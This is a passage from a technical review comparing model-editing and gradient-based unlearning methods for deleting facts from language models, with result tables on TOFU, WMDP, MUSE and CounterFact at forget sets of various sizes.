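Both models in the experiment are old and small by current standards. Wang and colleagues tried to use MEMIT on Llama-2-7B without success. Its efficacy, which measures how often an edit takes hold, never exceeded 0.75, compared with more than 0.96 on GPT-2 and GPT-J. They suspect the text sample, the choice of layers or the value of $\lambda$, and they left the problem for later. Until someone solves it, the results at this scale may not carry over even to other models of similar size.

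Lin and colleagues ran MEMIT on Llama 3.1, but with far fewer facts. They saw a similar pattern, in which gradient ascent drove perplexity above 1,000, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit kept the model usable but left some facts in place. The objection about retain terms also applies to their gradient ascent baseline. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes gradient difference and a KL version, but only on small TOFU forget sets. No replication at the scale of Wiki-Latest seems to have appeared by late 2026.

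*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison on tens of thousands of facts. It compares AlphaEdit, a closed-form editing method, with ReLearn, a gradient-based one, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using between 1 and 10,000 training samples. AlphaEdit changed the targeted knowledge more effectively, especially with little data, but it often altered related knowledge that should have stayed the same, which ReLearn preserved better. AlphaEdit also made the models less reliable on unfamiliar and adversarial questions.

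That is a good reason to be cautious about judging damage from three general tests. But Luo and colleagues' experiment neither confirms nor refutes the one on Wiki-Latest, because they redirected facts to new answers instead of deleting them, and they used the new answers as ReLearn's retain set. Many of their samples are also the same items with names swapped or questions reworded, so the 10,000 samples cover fewer than 10,000 separate facts.

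Ren and colleagues class LAW as a method that suppresses answers, while Wang and colleagues describe it as removing knowledge. The Wiki-Latest results don't show which description is right because they only cover what the model outputs. *GROM* argues that edits like MEMIT's suit specific associations better than broad collections of text. Wang and colleagues concede much of this when they list the need for triples as a limitation.

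In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) object that existing edits target single facts, although a deletion request often concerns everything about a person. MEMIT solves for all the keys together but finds each fact's replacement value separately, and Han and colleagues argue that these values can conflict. They instead gather many prompts about one subject and push the replacement values toward a common average before the usual linear solve.

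The objection matters a good deal for the Wiki-Latest figures, which count facts and not people. Suppose that a person has five facts in the forget set and that each one independently has LAW's 13.9% chance of surviving in GPT-J. The chance that at least one survives is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.139)^5 \approx 0.53$$

With MEMIT's 25.4%, it is 77%. Facts about the same person probably don't survive independently, so the true figures could be lower. Even so, a method that removes 86% of the facts could easily leave at least one fact about half the people who asked to be forgotten.

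## Direct comparisons on forget sets of 20 to 1,000 items

Smaller experiments use newer models than the Wiki-Latest comparison, and some include NPO, refusal fine-tuning and retain sets, which that comparison left out. The winner varies between experiments. AlphaEdit beat gradient difference in a test on 40 real-world facts, but NPO clearly beat AlphaEdit in a test on 180. On 400 TOFU pairs, one closed-form method came first and another came close to last.

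### 20 to 100 real-world facts

*Editing as Unlearning* deleted between 20 and 100 of TOFU's 217 real-world questions from Llama-2-7B. The remaining questions served as both the retain set and the test of retained knowledge. The editing methods replaced each old answer with a refusal. The paper calls one of its gradient-based methods DPO, but its formula is plain refusal fine-tuning with a retain term.

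The scores below are ROUGE-1 recall, which works like ROUGE-L recall but ignores word order. The unedited model scored 0.82.

| Method | 40 facts: forget set | 40 facts: retained | 80 facts: forget set | 80 facts: retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
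| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

WISE is an editing method but not a closed-form one, because it trains a separate side memory to hold the edits.

With 40 facts, MEMIT and gradient ascent both wrecked the model, and AlphaEdit had the best balance between forgetting and retention. The paper measures balance by subtracting the forget-set score from the retained score and adding 1, so 2 is ideal. AlphaEdit scored 1.61 and gradient difference 1.32 at 40 facts, but the gap narrowed at 80 facts, where they scored 1.64 and 1.60. With 100 facts, gradient difference scored 0.00 on the forget set and 0.78 on retained questions, for a balance of 1.78, which was higher than AlphaEdit had reached on any smaller set.

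However, gradient difference had an advantage because it trained on retained questions from the same small pool as the test questions, while AlphaEdit used only the forget set and a sample of general text.

The ranking also changed with the model. In Mistral-7B, gradient difference removed all 40 answers and scored 0.52 on the retained set, while AlphaEdit scored 0.26 on the forget set and 0.66 on the retained set. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference removed almost nothing (0.97 on the forget set), and AlphaEdit left more than half (0.52). The learning rates for the gradient-based methods came from the PISTOL paper, so gradient difference may have failed on Llama-3.1-8B only because the rate was too low for that model.

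MEMIT's collapse on 40 facts is odd, since it deleted about 30,000 facts from GPT-J with little damage. One possible cause is that *Editing as Unlearning* estimated $KK^{\top}$ from only 1,000 passages of ordinary text to save computation, whereas Meng and colleagues used 100,000. But AlphaEdit used the same small sample and did not collapse. *Editing as Unlearning* attributes the collapse to the number of edits and discusses them as a sequence, which suggests that it applied them one after another. Doing so would lose MEMIT's advantage of solving for all the facts together. Wang and colleagues' failure to get MEMIT working on Llama-2-7B also suggests that the model is part of the problem.

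### Merging several questions into one edit

*Editing as Unlearning* made MEMIT viable with query merging, which joins several questions into one long prompt and gives that prompt a single refusal as its new answer. This is possible only because every deleted fact can have the same reply, whereas each inserted fact needs its own answer.

With 80 facts to delete from Llama-2-7B, merging had these effects on MEMIT:

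| Questions per edit | Number of edits | Forget set | Retained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Merging four or five questions made MEMIT about as good as AlphaEdit. Merging fewer made the model collapse, and merging more left many of the old answers in place. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, which edits one fact at a time in a single layer, improved similarly.

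The number of edits can't be the whole explanation. When MEMIT deleted 20 facts without merging, the retained score fell to 0.21, but 20 merged edits covering 80 facts left it at 0.71. A long prompt with several subjects may produce an edit that does less damage. It is also unclear how far merging would scale, since at five questions per edit, the 40,182 Wiki-Latest facts in GPT-J would still need about 8,000 edits.

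### Newly trained facts

The results were quite different when the facts were new to the model. *Editing as Unlearning* fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on PISTOL's 400 questions about contracts until it answered them all correctly, then deleted 20 of them. AlphaEdit removed the targeted answers but also most of the others, lowering the score on retained questions to 0.25. That score was 0.80 with gradient difference, 0.86 with refusal fine-tuning and 0.69 even with plain gradient ascent, and these three methods scored between 0.16 and 0.25 on the forget set.

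When the forget set grew to 40 questions, AlphaEdit's score on the retained contracts fell to 0.01. The same model still scored 0.73 on real-world questions, so AlphaEdit had erased the contracts as a group without destroying the model's general knowledge. This is probably because AlphaEdit protects only the kinds of keys found in its sample of general text, which contains nothing like these invented contracts.

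Refusal fine-tuning produced the same pattern at 40 questions, despite its retain term. The contract questions all look alike, so the model may have learned to refuse all of them. Gradient difference avoided this and kept 0.80 on the other contracts.

The version of *Editing as Unlearning* published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 still concludes that AlphaEdit and WISE are strong baselines, especially for facts from a model's original training.

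### 180 facts with tuned learning rates

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) reached nearly the opposite result in *GONE*, which tested facts the models had learned in their original training. They drew the facts from Wikidata and kept only questions that the models answered correctly. The training set had 180 direct questions. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and trained the gradient-based methods for three passes with LoRA.

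The scores here are ROUGE-L, and the retained facts are ones that have no close connection to the deleted answers:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: forget set | Llama-3-8B: retained | Mistral-7B: forget set | Mistral-7B: retained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before deletion | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| WISE | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
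| Gradient difference | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| DPO | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| NEDS | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

NPO forgot more than AlphaEdit and retained far more in both models. Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, also trains on up to ten related facts for each deleted one. It removed every direct answer, but in Llama-3-8B it retained less than NPO.

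Gradient ascent also avoided the collapse seen in other experiments. In Mistral-7B, it removed nearly all the answers and kept a high retained score. A short run at a suitable learning rate can evidently end before the unbounded loss does much harm. In Llama-3-8B, the same method caused little forgetting.

NPO raised the retained score in Llama-3-8B from 0.73 to 0.94, but deleting facts can't teach a model other facts. Either the model began to word its answers more like the references, or it had extra training on similar questions. The size of NPO's advantage is therefore uncertain, though AlphaEdit's large losses in both models are hard to explain by wording alone.

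Dahal and colleagues also tested methods on everyday associations from ConceptNet, a database that records facts such as what objects are used for. AlphaEdit and WISE seemed to do better on these than gradient ascent and NPO. Dahal and colleagues did not test MEMIT.

### 200 and 400 TOFU pairs

*GROM* comes closest to a full comparison. It compared MEMIT, AlphaEdit, ZeroUnlearn and GROM with NPO, gradient difference and refusal fine-tuning. The four older editors (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and ZeroUnlearn) received the same retain data as GROM and used the same procedure for finding new values, so they differed from one another only in how they computed the weight change.

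The 400-pair test used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters and the 200-pair test used Llama-2-7B, so differences between their results may come from the model or from the size of the forget set.

The first three columns of the next table describe the old answers, and lower values mean more forgetting. The final score is the average of model utility and a forgetting score, which is 1 minus the mean of those three columns.

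| Method | ROUGE-L | Answer probability | Extraction strength | Model utility | Final score, 400 pairs | Final score, 200 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before deletion | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MEMIT | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
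| ZeroUnlearn | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| GROM | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gradient difference | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| NPO | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| AltPO | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.71 | – |
| Refusal, plain training | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.64 | – |
| Refusal, preference training | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

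AltPO trains the model to prefer an alternative answer to the old one.

At 400 pairs, the closed-form methods scored between 0.56 and 0.75 and the gradient-based ones between 0.53 and 0.73. A method's family is therefore a poor predictor of its score.

Whether a method directly lowers the probability of the old answer seems to matter more. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and plain refusal training all train or edit the model to give a new reply. Their outputs contain few words from the old answers, but the model still assigns those answers average probabilities of 0.44 to 0.62. GROM, SimNPO and AltPO directly lower the old answer's probability, to 0.07 or less. AlphaEdit on 200 pairs is an extreme case, because its replies had almost nothing in common with the old answers, yet extraction strength was still 0.92, meaning the model could finish nearly every old answer after a short beginning.

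Preference-based refusal training also penalizes the old answer, but its results were inconsistent. The old answer's average probability after training was 0.00 in the 400-pair test and 0.60 in the 200-pair test.

### How much better is GROM?

GROM has the highest final score in both tests, but the score also rises with forgetting beyond the level of a model that never saw the data. That model scores only 0.70 in the 400-pair test, below GROM, AltPO and preference-based refusal training. If the goal is to behave like that model, AltPO and SimNPO come much closer on the three forgetting measures. GROM does better if the goal is to make the old answers as unlikely as possible.

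GROM's utility score also hides a loss. It equals the unedited model's 0.60, but ROUGE-L on questions about real authors fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and on world facts from 0.83 to 0.71. Higher scores on the probability-based parts of the utility measure made up for this. NPO kept 0.76 and 0.79 on the same questions. On the retained fictitious authors, GROM did better, with 0.71 against NPO's 0.66, while MEMIT fell to 0.31. The 200-pair test shows the same trade more strongly:

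| Questions about | Before deletion | GROM | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retained fictitious authors | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Real authors | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| World facts | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GROM took its protected keys from TOFU's retain set, which would explain why it preserved knowledge of the fictitious authors best. Someone who cares more about the model's general knowledge might prefer NPO or SimNPO despite their lower final scores.

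GROM's lead also comes partly from weighting that spares words common in the retain set, not just from the linear solve. When the experimenters turned this weighting off, the final score fell to 0.727 in both tests, level with preference-based refusal training on 400 pairs and with SimNPO on 200. A gradient-based method could use similar weights, so a fairer test would have given them to NPO as well.

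GROM was also tuned separately for each benchmark, and its utility depends heavily on that tuning. In the paper's sensitivity test on 400 pairs, utility was 0.585 with a retain weight of 100 and 0.295 with a weight of 25, while a weight of 10 ruined the model, with a utility of 0.036. The main results list 0.60 for the same settings as the 0.585 run, so even GROM's small lead over NPO's 0.57 is somewhat uncertain.

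The gradient-based methods used published training recipes. Gradient difference dropped from 0.77, the second-best score on 200 pairs, to 0.53, the worst in the table for 400 pairs. With 400 pairs, the model kept nearly all its utility but forgot little. The training run seems to have been too short or too gentle for the new model, so the result is weak evidence of the method's limits.

### Hazardous knowledge, news and books

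*GROM* also reports results on WMDP and MUSE, where MEMIT and AlphaEdit could not take part because the data are not triples.

On WMDP's biology questions, Llama-3-8B started with 73% correct answers and 65% on MMLU:

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|
| GROM | 29% | 55% |
| NPO | 27% | 51% |
| SimNPO | 25% | 44% |
| Refusal, plain training | 34% | 47% |
| Refusal, preference training | 33% | 44% |
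| Gradient difference | 27% | 26% |

GROM kept the most general knowledge, while NPO and SimNPO forgot slightly more of the target material. GROM scored 0.63 on the paper's combined measure and NPO scored 0.62, a difference too small to establish a winner from one run. GROM took its protected keys from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the paper describes this choice as essential for preserving MMLU accuracy.

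The ranking of methods on MUSE depends heavily on how one weighs its scores. On BBC news, GROM reduced recall of the targeted content to 24.0, much lower than NPO or SimNPO did. But it also cut recall of the retained news by more than half, a larger loss than with either of them. GROM still ranked first overall, with 55.9 to SimNPO's 49.8, because of its privacy score. This score measures how well an attacker can tell the deleted texts from texts the model never saw, compared with a retrained model, which scores zero. GROM scored −3.8 and SimNPO 72.9.

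Averaging the scores in the same way but without privacy reverses the order, giving SimNPO 58.0, NPO 53.9 and GROM 53.3. On the Harry Potter books, GROM scores 76.2 to SimNPO's 70.8 with privacy included, but 73.0 to 74.1 without it. GROM kept 65.6 of the original 67.0 points of retained recall, while SimNPO kept 48.3. SimNPO removed all measured recall of the books, whereas GROM left 36.9 points, more than the 28.9 of a retrained model.

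### 1,000 facts without a retain set

Lin and colleagues ran the largest of these deletion tests. They removed 1,000 facts at a time from three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and allowed each method only the forget set, although the editors still used a general Wikipedia sample. Their facts came from CounterFact, zsRE and MQuAKE, a collection of multi-step questions that they split into single steps. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

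| Method | CounterFact: old answers | CounterFact: neighbors | CounterFact: perplexity | zsRE: old answers | zsRE: perplexity | MQuAKE: old answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before deletion | 27.7 | 23.4 | 7.5 | 40.7 | 7.5 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 | 0.1 | over 1,000 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning to a new answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 275 | 20.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| MEMIT | 5.3 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 34.6 | 7.6 | 29.9 |
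| AlphaEdit | 0.5 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 33.5 | 7.9 | 29.7 |
| ZeroUnlearn, gradient version | 0.0 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 31.4 | 8.2 | 27.5 |

These scores start well below 100 because Lin and colleagues did not limit the test to facts the model knew. MEMIT's 5.3 on CounterFact is therefore 19% of the original score.

On CounterFact, more forgetting came with more damage to facts about neighboring subjects. MEMIT lowered the neighbor score by 16%, AlphaEdit by 34% and ZeroUnlearn by 43%. Perplexity barely reflected this damage. Results also varied by model. MEMIT left 62% of the CounterFact score in Llama-3.2-3B but 5% in Qwen3-4B.

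On zsRE, no method that kept perplexity within 10% of its starting value cut the original score by more than about a quarter in any of the three models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give a new answer halved the score, but it also raised perplexity by a third and lowered the neighbor score by about a third.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with MEMIT deleting zsRE facts more completely than CounterFact facts. The scoring may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues define their score as the average probability of the old answer, while *GROM* describes the same test code as checking whether the model still predicts the old answer's tokens. If the test supplies the beginning of a long answer before scoring the rest, an edit that changes only the model's first word will appear to have removed little. Wang and colleagues let the model write freely, so the same edit would count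 as a success.

GROM's zsRE result fits this explanation. In the same test with 50 facts, it lowered the score in Llama-3.1-8B from 40.4 to 4.1, compared with 35.2 after MEMIT and 34.1 after AlphaEdit. GROM suppresses the tokens of the old answer directly, so supplying the beginning of that answer would help the model less. Accuracy on neighboring facts did not fall. But for this test GROM edited only the model's final matrix, which produces the token scores. The earlier layers still compute the same states for any given input, so any information about a fact that those states held before the edit is still there.

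The 1,000-fact test does not include NPO or refusal fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues tested NPO separately on Llama-3.2-3B, where the ZeroUnlearn scores match those for 50 facts. NPO left a CounterFact score of 17.0, compared with 0.4 for ZeroUnlearn, and barely changed perplexity. It had hardly changed the model, which suggests too few steps or too low a learning rate. Updating all the weights instead of three layers made little difference.

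### Why the rankings conflict

The results conflict partly because the studies differ in where the facts came from and what data protected the rest. AlphaEdit did well on real-world facts in Llama-2-7B and badly on newly learned contracts. The general text sample it uses for protection covers the first kind of knowledge but not the second. In *GROM*, the editing methods had TOFU's retain data, yet AlphaEdit still did poorly on 200 pairs, so better protection isn't always enough. Gradient-based methods also depend on their retain data. Gradient ascent collapsed in Lin and colleagues' tests, which allowed no retain set, but gradient difference, which uses one, kept its models usable in nearly every test.

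Training settings matter at least as much. Gradient difference almost completely failed to forget in one Llama 3.1 test but came second in *GROM*'s 200-pair test. NPO barely changed the model in Lin and colleagues' comparison but was one of the strongest methods after Dahal and colleagues tuned its learning rate. No change or total collapse is therefore weak evidence against a method unless the experimenter has tried other settings.

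Implementation differences can be just as large. In *Editing as Unlearning*, ROME wrecked Llama-2-7B after editing only 20 to 100 facts. In Lin and colleagues' 1,000-fact test, it did not meaningfully change the old answers or the perplexity. A thousand successive edits should either change the facts or harm the model, so the edits in that test probably did not accumulate. On TOFU, ROME scored slightly higher than MEMIT at both sizes.

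Most of these papers test their authors' own method. ZeroUnlearn did better overall than AlphaEdit in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but it fell behind in *GROM*'s 400-pair test, where GROM came first. NEDS forgot the most in the paper that introduced it. Such results can arise without any unfairness, because researchers usually know best how to tune their own method and choose tests that suit the problem it was designed to solve. GROM's lead deserves less confidence until someone else reproduces it with carefully tuned competitors.

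Luo and colleagues compared AlphaEdit and ReLearn on knowledge of economics, physics, history and biology, which GPT-4o had arranged into hierarchies from broad concepts down to specific cases. AlphaEdit's changes spread further than intended, especially for broad concepts, while ReLearn's changes often failed to reach related questions that should have changed. More training data sometimes made a model's answers contradict one another, and knowledge of history was harder to change than knowledge of some other subjects.

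*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* tested ROME, WISE and IKE, which puts the new information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. It found that editing can forget better than standard unlearning methods in some settings, but that limiting the damage to the targeted facts is difficult. The study used a fixed number of edits on newly trained facts. None of the three editors solves for a large batch of facts at once, so the results offer little guidance on MEMIT or LAW.

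None of these studies tests MEMIT, NPO and refusal fine-tuning together on more than 400 items. *GROM* tests all three on at most 400 pairs, and Lin and colleagues test MEMIT on 1,000 facts but leave out the other two. These studies therefore do not show how well-tuned versions would rank on thousands of facts. *GROM*'s results are a poor basis for predicting that ranking, because its two forget sets differ in size by only a factor of two and the change of model between them moved gradient difference from second place to last.

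## What happens to each method alone as the forget set grows

The effect of forget set size is clearest in experiments that vary only the number of facts and keep the method, the model and the collection of facts the same. For closed-form methods, nearly all of these experiments insert new answers instead of deleting old ones. MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch with moderate damage, but when it inserts them one at a time, the model abruptly starts losing the earlier ones after about 1,400. For gradient-based unlearning, the largest such experiment used NPO to delete 3,600 facts, and the model stayed usable once the experimenters gave the retain set much more weight.

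### Up to 10,000 facts in one batch

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert false CounterFact statements into GPT-J in batches of 17 sizes, from a single fact to 10,000. They counted an insertion as successful if the model then found the new answer more likely than the true one. These are the results for 10,000 facts, in percent except for fluency, which falls when a model repeats itself:

| Model and method | Successful insertions | Successful when reworded | Neighboring facts intact | Fluency |
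|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 294 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 590 |
| GPT-NeoX before editing | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606 |

Almost all of MEMIT's insertions worked, both in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but the score on facts about neighboring subjects fell by about 10 points. ROME scored 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing at random between two answers. It had worked well up to 10 facts and began to fail at 32. Fine-tuning severely damaged the model's writing, even though Meng and colleagues had tuned its weight decay for exactly this number of facts.

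Another experiment tested whether a varied batch is harder than a uniform one by mixing two relations in batches of up to 700 facts. MEMIT scored close to the average of its scores on the two relations alone. Some relations, such as the sport an athlete plays, were harder for every method, so a forget set full of them could give worse results than a mixed one of the same size.

### Why these curves don't carry over to deletion

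MEMIT did much worse at deleting facts from GPT-J than at inserting them. It inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements with 98.9% success, but when Wang and colleagues used it to delete 5,702 CounterFact facts, 20.6% of them remained.

Part of the gap comes from the experiments using different facts. GPT-J knows only about 27% of CounterFact, so most of the 10,000 insertions replaced an answer the model would not have given. The deletion experiment used only facts the model knew. The scoring also differs. An insertion succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, while a deletion fails if the old answer appears anywhere in ten generated tokens.

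The settings also favored insertion. Meng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 15,000 for 10,000 facts, which weighs 1.5 ordinary keys against each fact. Wang and colleagues used about 18 per fact, which protects the model better but weakens the edit.

The insertion curves are therefore better evidence of how damage grows than of how many old answers remain. They are only a rough guide even to damage, because deletion can assign the same new answer to every fact.

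### One large batch or many small ones

A developer who receives deletion requests over several months can't solve for all of them at once. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the extreme case by inserting CounterFact statements one at a time. They found that the model loses earlier edits gradually at first, then a great many abruptly. With ROME on GPT-J, the abrupt loss came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample of facts. With MEMIT, it came after about 1,400 in a run of 2,000.

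Gupta and colleagues trace both phases to the edited layers drifting from their original weights, while the rest of the model still works only with outputs close to the original ones. With ROME, editing a single fact can cause the abrupt loss. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones and disabled even a previously unedited model. The fact at which MEMIT broke down did no such harm when they edited it first, so MEMIT's damage had built up over many edits.

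GPT-J kept most of its performance on four language tasks during the MEMIT run, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before the abrupt phase.

Results for intermediate batch sizes conflict. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) inserted 4,096 facts into one layer of Llama-3-8B in batches of different sizes. A single batch of 4,096 had the lowest edit success, and four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result, although larger batches did less damage to neighboring facts. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that MEMIT worked best with all requests in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. With batches of 20 on Llama-3-8B, success on earlier edits fell quickly as new ones were added.

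The second result fits MEMIT's formula better, because the formula protects the keys of ordinary text but not those of earlier edits, so each new batch can overwrite the previous ones. Yoon and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ with batches of 1,024, which may be why that size performed best. If the forget set is complete from the start, one batch is the safer choice with MEMIT, though not necessarily in a single layer.

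In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), performance generally fell as batches grew to as many as 2,048 facts.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

AlphaEdit protects earlier edits, but the model begins to degrade after about 5,000 successive edits, and the damage becomes severe. By 10,000, the model's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1, although it had not collapsed completely. Suresh and Hariharan also found that large numbers of successive edits worsened refusal behavior on a safety test, which would be an unfortunate side effect for a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge.

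AlphaEdit can also damage a model in batch editing, not just in successive edits, if it protects the wrong abilities. The Wikipedia sample that AlphaEdit and MEMIT rely on contains little mathematics or code. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced this sample with text that the model generated from a single random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit insertions, Qwen3-8B solved 79.9% of the GSM8K math problems with the new sample, compared with 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample.

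A similar test used MEMIT to make 2,000 insertions in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2, whose training data are public. GSM8K accuracy was 35.2% with the Wikipedia sample and 48.5% with a sample of the model's pretraining data. But better samples only delay the damage. With self-generated text, OLMo-2's combined score for preserved abilities was 0.91 after 1,000 edits, 0.56 after 3,000 and 0.16 after 5,000.

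The Wiki-Latest test could not have revealed such damage in GPT-J, which could solve hardly any GSM8K problems even before the deletion. A current model can solve more of them, so its score has more room to fall.

### Claims of 100,000 to 2 million edits

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, claim by far the largest total, with up to 2 million insertions in successive batches. For each fact, UltraEdit records the vector entering the edited matrix and the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. It rescales both with running averages over all the edits so far and turns the gradient into a target change. A ridge regression then gives the weight change:

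$$\Delta = (H^{\top}H + I)^{-1}H^{\top}V$$

Each row of $H$ is the recorded vector for one fact, and the matching row of $V$ is its target change. The formula is close to MEMIT's, transposed, with the identity matrix in place of $KK^{\top}$. UltraEdit needs no sample of ordinary text, and Gu and colleagues argue that its running averages serve the same purpose. But those averages come only from edited facts, so the method has no direct information about the knowledge it should leave unchanged.

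The edited model's general performance was not measured after 2 million edits. This is a serious gap, because a model can have a high success rate on inserted answers even if the edits have ruined its general performance.

UltraEdit did worse in an independent test. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, used it to edit up to 100,000 zsRE facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models' general abilities declined sharply beyond 20,000 edits, and the success rate was low throughout. UltraEdit is therefore weak evidence that closed-form deletion could handle hundreds of thousands of facts.

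### Gradient-based unlearning from 40 to 3,600 pairs

The experiments on TOFU vary the size of an actual deletion. *Negative Preference Optimization* ran gradient ascent, NPO and refusal fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B with 40, 200 and 400 pairs to forget, then extended the test to 90% of the data. Forget quality above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting:

| Pairs to forget | Retain weight | Forget quality, NPO with retain term | Did a method without NPO exceed 0.05? |
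|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 40 | 1 | near 1 | Yes |
| 200 | 1 | above 0.05 | No |
| 400 | 1 | above 0.05 | No |
| 800 | 1 | above 0.05 | No |
| 1,200 | 1 | above 0.05 | No |
| 2,000 | 1 | about 0.001 | No |
| 2,000 | 5 | above 0.05 | – |
| 3,600 | 12 | above 0.05 | – |

With the heavier retain weights, model utility also stayed above 0.55 at 2,000 and 3,600 pairs. The slower drift that the NPO theorem predicts thus seems to help in practice, but only if the retain weight increases with the size of the forget set.

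A stronger retain term can even improve forgetting. With 400 pairs, utility rose steadily as the retain weight increased from 0 to 5, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then fell. The paper suggests that the retain data preserve the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, which brings the model closer to one that never saw the forget set.

The contrast between 40 pairs and the larger sets partly reflects the statistical test. Forget quality is a p-value, and a test on more questions detects smaller differences. If both samples contain $n$ truth ratios, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value below 0.05 when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds roughly

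$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The permitted gap is 0.30 for 40 questions, 0.14 for 200 and 0.11 for 300, the most the experimenters scored. A method that is equally imperfect at both sizes could therefore pass at 40 pairs and fail at 200. The number of questions stays at 300 from 400 pairs upward, so a stricter test can't explain the drop in NPO's score at 2,000 pairs.

In its comparison of methods on up to 400 pairs, the paper also plots each method at the training pass where its forget quality peaked. A developer could not find that pass without a retrained model to compare against.

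Deleting 3,600 TOFU pairs is also easier in one respect than deleting 3,600 ordinary facts. The model learned all 4,000 pairs in a short fine-tuning run just before the deletion, so removing 90% of them mostly means undoing that run, a shortcut that doesn't exist for facts from the original training. The retain set then has only 400 pairs. If each forget example comes with one random retain example, the model trains on each retained pair about nine times per pass through the forget set, which would by itself help keep its score on those pairs high.

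Some work on unlearning "at scale" concerns the size of the model rather than the forget set. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes but deleted only 400 TOFU pairs. After unlearning, larger models retained more than smaller ones and forgot roughly as well.

Their method addresses the problem of when to stop training, which grows with the forget set. It compares the score of each token to be forgotten with the scores of the most likely alternatives, and stops once the old token no longer dominates at enough positions. This rule needs no retrained model. If at least 18 tokens of a 20-token answer each have a probability of at most 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is at most $0.5^{18}$, or about 4 in a million. The rule is untested on runs with thousands of facts, where training might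 do too much damage before the rule stops it.

### From 10 people to 20

RWKU is a collection of paragraphs about famous people, used as forget sets to remove what a model knows about them. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) used it to remove knowledge of 10 people at once from Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every version of the question, including rewordings.

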